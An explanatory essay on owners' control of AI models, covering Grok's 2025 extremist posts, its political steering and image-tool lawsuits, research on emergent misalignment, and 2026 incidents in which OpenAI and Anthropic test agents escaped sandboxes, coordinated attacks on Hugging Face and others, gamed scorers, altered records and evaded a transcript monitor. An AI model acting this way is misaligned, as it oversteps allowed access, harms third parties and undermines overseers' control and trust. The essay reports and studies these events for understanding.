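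The faulty code ran for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening but left private chats open. xAI also deleted posts and began blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

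xAI had deliberately asked Grok for politically incorrect answers and, by its own account, had accidentally restored the old instructions. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to the posts. xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" prompt after the posts but brought back a version on 15 July, so it apparently didn't think the prompt alone had caused them. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

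xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the same weights could produce ordinary answers or praise for Hitler, depending on the text that came with a question. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised. He told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. On that account, a phrase like "politically incorrect" makes many kinds of text more likely, and its author may have had only one kind in mind.

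### Deference to Musk

That same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When AFP asked whether people should colonise Mars, Grok first searched for Musk's latest posts on the subject, then presented his view as its main answer. The researcher Jeremy Howard asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it again consulted Musk's posts.

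It isn't clear that anyone at xAI wanted Grok 4 to check Musk's opinions, since doing so visibly is embarrassing for a company that advertises its chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking". *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* suggests that fine-tuning or hidden instructions caused the behaviour, and reports that xAI appears to have removed it with a new system prompt.

Grok has since publicly criticised Musk at least once, in November 2026, for being friendly on X with someone whom *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes as a Nazi. Musk may tolerate such answers, or his engineers may not have found a way to prevent them without making Grok flatter him again.

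### How far Grok's politics moved

The New York Times tested whether xAI's prompts had the political effect Musk wanted. It asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The results, and answers that users saw on X, include some clear successes for Musk.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
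|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | May prompt: cannot say without neutral statistics | 6 July prompt: the left |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |

Musk had seen the first answer about Western civilisation and promised to "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The new answer matched one of his well-known concerns. xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and The Decoder reports that its answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is strong evidence that the prompt caused much of the public version's slant.

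The steering was less successful across the full set of 41 questions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, as Musk wanted, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025).

In an X post reproduced by Maginative, Musk blamed the training data, saying that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing text. This could explain why some answers didn't change as he wanted, but not why they moved further left. The version without the prompt gave fairly neutral answers, which also suggests that the data's slant was small or that later training had already corrected for much of it.

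More recent tests point to a further move to the right. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. An AI judge scored the answers about abortion from 0 (most opposed) to 10. In February 2026, Grok 3's answers matched the views of users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. In July, Grok 4.3's answers to liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7, while its answers to strong conservatives still matched their views, at 0.83.

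Timoneda points out that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this or it was a side effect of other training, although it fits Musk's public views. Some of Grok's other answers are harder to reconcile with the company's stated aim of truth-seeking, because a truth-seeking model would give users the same facts whatever their views. On climate change, Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. It sided outright with sceptics in about a quarter of its answers to them.

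In the same tests, however, Grok condemned Nazism in every conversation, even with users who had expressed sympathy for it. These were private conversations with a newer model, so they don't rule out the public account repeating its posts of July 2025, but xAI evidently did not leave Grok with a general tendency to praise Hitler.

Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, provides a larger sample. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, the researchers estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives, minus the probability that the author supported liberals. By this measure, Grokipedia was to the right of Wikipedia in 89% of 572 biographies of Republican politicians, by 0.126 on average. The average difference was only 0.001 for the 590 Democratic biographies, and there was also little difference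 across all 98,013 matched biographies. The slant was no greater in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, which is some evidence that nobody had adjusted articles to help his candidates.

### The image tool

In December 2025 Grok began letting all users generate and edit images. Within weeks people were using it to make realistic sexualised images of real people, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over these images on 23 November 2026. New Mexico followed on 1 December.

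The two sides disagree about what the owner chose. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users, so that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". New Mexico also alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), though the state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which now runs Grok, replies that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

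If the states are right, the owner partly got the behaviour it wanted. Musk's companies wanted a model with fewer limits than its competitors and built one. But a company can want a tool that produces nudity and still not want sexual images of real people or children. The model and its filters then have to tell these apart in every request, including requests from people trying to fool them. It is easy to remove a general safeguard, but much harder to keep exactly the refusals the owner still wants.

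The tool ran on the companies' own service, so they could have withdrawn it at any time. Withdrawing it would have prevented new images, but would not have retrieved the ones people had already saved and shared.

### Training that spreads too far or not far enough

xAI's mistakes in 2025 mostly involved prompts and surrounding software. Experiments show that retraining a model can go wrong too, by changing its behaviour in areas far from the examples in the training data.

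Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning to the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in response to new programming requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It proposed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

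The researchers trained three other kinds of model for comparison:

- One learned from secure code.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

None of them developed similar broad misbehaviour. The last comparison is the most informative because only the request changed and the code was identical. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, and training a model to write such code may also strengthen the rest of that character.

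In a second experiment, which used only numbers, the researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued 14,927 number sequences. They then removed that instruction and trained GPT-4o on the results. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The retrained model also gave some harmful answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training examples. An engineer who read the data might have thought the numbers odd but probably would not have predicted the harmful answers.

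These results are limited because an AI model judged the answers, and because a bad reply to a question about ruling the world doesn't establish how much harm a model would do in practice. Other researchers also found that further training on a small number of good examples reduced the damage. The experiments don't directly explain Grok's posts about Hitler, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions rather than its weights. But they show that an owner who trains a model to be, say, more provocative risks giving it other traits of provocative people.

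Good behaviour can spread too. In Anthropic's work on ethical dilemmas, practice at giving advice improved how Claude acted. That work was one of a series of attempts to improve Claude's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tried several kinds of training data and tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

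| Examples in the training data | Amount | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude resists them and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The most obvious method, training Claude on thousands of examples very like the test, barely worked at first. It worked much better once the examples included reasons, but Claude did no better in broader audits of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like these, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

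The advice data did carry over, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Small details in how it was prepared mattered. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misconduct rose to 19%. They say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work and can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

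In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote less encouragingly in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character, Lindsey wrote, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, which was one good method among many attempts. Training on insecure code had the opposite problem, because it changed behaviour far more widely than its trainers intended.

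Lindsey also worries that the causes of bad behaviour are becoming harder to find. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Anthropic's researchers are trying to inspect the models' internal activity instead.

### What owning every layer adds

Musk can change Grok much faster than most people can change a model they use. When he dislikes an answer, his engineers can rewrite the prompt the same day, retrain the model or take it offline, and they need nobody's permission. The Pentagon had to wait for Anthropic to train another version of Claude, and Alibaba can't alter the copies of Qwen on Airbnb's machines. Musk also owns X, so his companies can delete Grok's posts.

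An owner of every layer can also try to change its model's behaviour as often as it likes, but each attempt brings new risks. xAI changed Grok's instructions at least four times between 6 and 15 July 2025. If one change in 20 had a serious side effect that the company's tests missed, making one change a week would give about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one such failure in a year. Better testing would lower that chance.

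Some of this record may reflect carelessness more than any limit on what owners can do. Two employees changed Grok's prompt without approval within three months, and a more disciplined company would probably have prevented the second change. Care improves an owner's chances, as when Anthropic greatly reduced Claude's misconduct by running many experiments and checking the results in unfamiliar situations. But it doesn't make the outcome predictable. OpenAI found references to goblins spreading through its models despite its experience, and the researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code were surprised by what it learned.

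An owner also has to notice a problem before stopping it. Grok's praise for Hitler was public and shocking, so xAI heard about it within hours. The change in its answers about abortion was spread across separate conversations and depended on who was asking. If refusals count as neutral, Grok's average score moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 between the two versions Timoneda tested, so a company that watched only the average could easily have missed the change.

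## AI agents that broke into computers in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents spent parts of three days breaking into another company's computers. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test they were taking, so it could have stopped them at any time. But unlike Grok's posts about Hitler, the agents' actions weren't public, and OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

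### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it runs the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

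Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. By 8 July they had turned a shared OpenAI service into a message board and found a way onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private collections of code. They also used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies.

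OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

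Most of the agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had worked out the right answers within hours, but thought the scorer would also check how they had found them. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all showed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions. But OpenAI's scorer only checked the answer, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

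Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A robot in the off-switch game leaves the decision to its human when it is unsure, but some of these agents left it to one another. One agent stopped to question the attack, then carried on after another posted "GO".

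OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the published version. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing.

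| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled later alarms did not realise how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service and blocked the known way in |
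| 7 July | – | Restarted the security tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems | Began an investigation and started stopping the test |
| 20 July | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, and the two companies connected the events |

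The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own research computers. Agents in one test took control of the machine running their sandbox and moved into connected systems. In another test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. The agents gained control of a cluster of research computers and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

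Many of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI therefore did not knowingly end the attack, although it was running every agent involved.

OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what had happened, but finding everything took time. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July they reported shutting down all work using that family of research models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

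Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has published a total cost. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials and repair its systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, but it paused some training of models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

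### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR and disclosed it in September. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

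An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
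| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised it was not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |

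In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic revised this view after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

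Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

METR documented dozens more incidents involving agents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

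### Careless owners or badly behaved models

These may have been ordinary failures of security and supervision. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service, and it wasn't using its monitors on this test. It says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Both companies were also able to stop using the models involved once they knew what had happened.

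More care would have helped, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. An owner can add more barriers and closer monitoring, but monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents. Those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but one that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

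The other explanation is that better-aligned models would not have attacked anyone, even with the same poor security. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models may behave differently on the real internet.

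Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI also traced some of its agents' behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Agents tried to probe off-limits systems more often as training went on. The boat that circled for points exploited its reward in a similar way, but it could act only within its game.

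After the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they were run with the instructions and software of its public products. If a company ran 20,000 agents and each had a one in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Making each agent 100 times less likely to attack would reduce this to about 2%.

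The calculation assumes that agents act independently, but OpenAI's agents did not. More than 90% of those already active on the message board joined the attack, so one agent that found a way in could have recruited many others. A company that runs agents on this scale therefore needs them to behave very reliably, and the rates in Anthropic's simulation were far too high for that.

The agents could reach other companies because security was poor, and they tried to partly because of how they were trained. Either proper isolation or much better behaviour would probably have prevented most of these incidents. Isolation was easier to fix quickly, but it would not help a customer who wants an agent to work on the internet.

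These incidents are weaker evidence about more capable systems. OpenAI's agents were easy to notice for anyone who was looking, since they posted over 70,000 messages and files and had earlier crashed a service. They tried to fool the automated scorer and altered some records of their own actions, but METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. A more capable system that tried to avoid detection might leave far less evidence. METR did not investigate whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

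OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents. That is a reason not to expect frequent repeats, but other combinations could also cause trouble. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning and might be the last one people get.

### Who is responsible

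On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over alleged conduct that he calls a "public nuisance". The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from that conduct (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

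No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it missed early signs and ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, but it has not accepted that it deceived anyone or broke the law. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an alert from its own security tool and the investigation that followed.

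California's case is roughly that OpenAI ran models it could not reliably control in a place they could escape from. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI controlled what its agents did. The law often treats owners this way. For example, someone whose dog bites a neighbour may have to pay even if the dog ignored every command. Liability gives owners a reason to build better fences and train their dogs, but it doesn't ensure that the dogs will obey.

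Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations are involved. In Anthropic's incidents, one company trained the models and another built the faulty tests. A court might hold either or both responsible, depending on their contract and on what each should have checked.

Tracing an attack could be even harder with open-weight models. If somebody downloaded one and its agents broke into a company's computers, the company might never find out whose machines the agents had run on.
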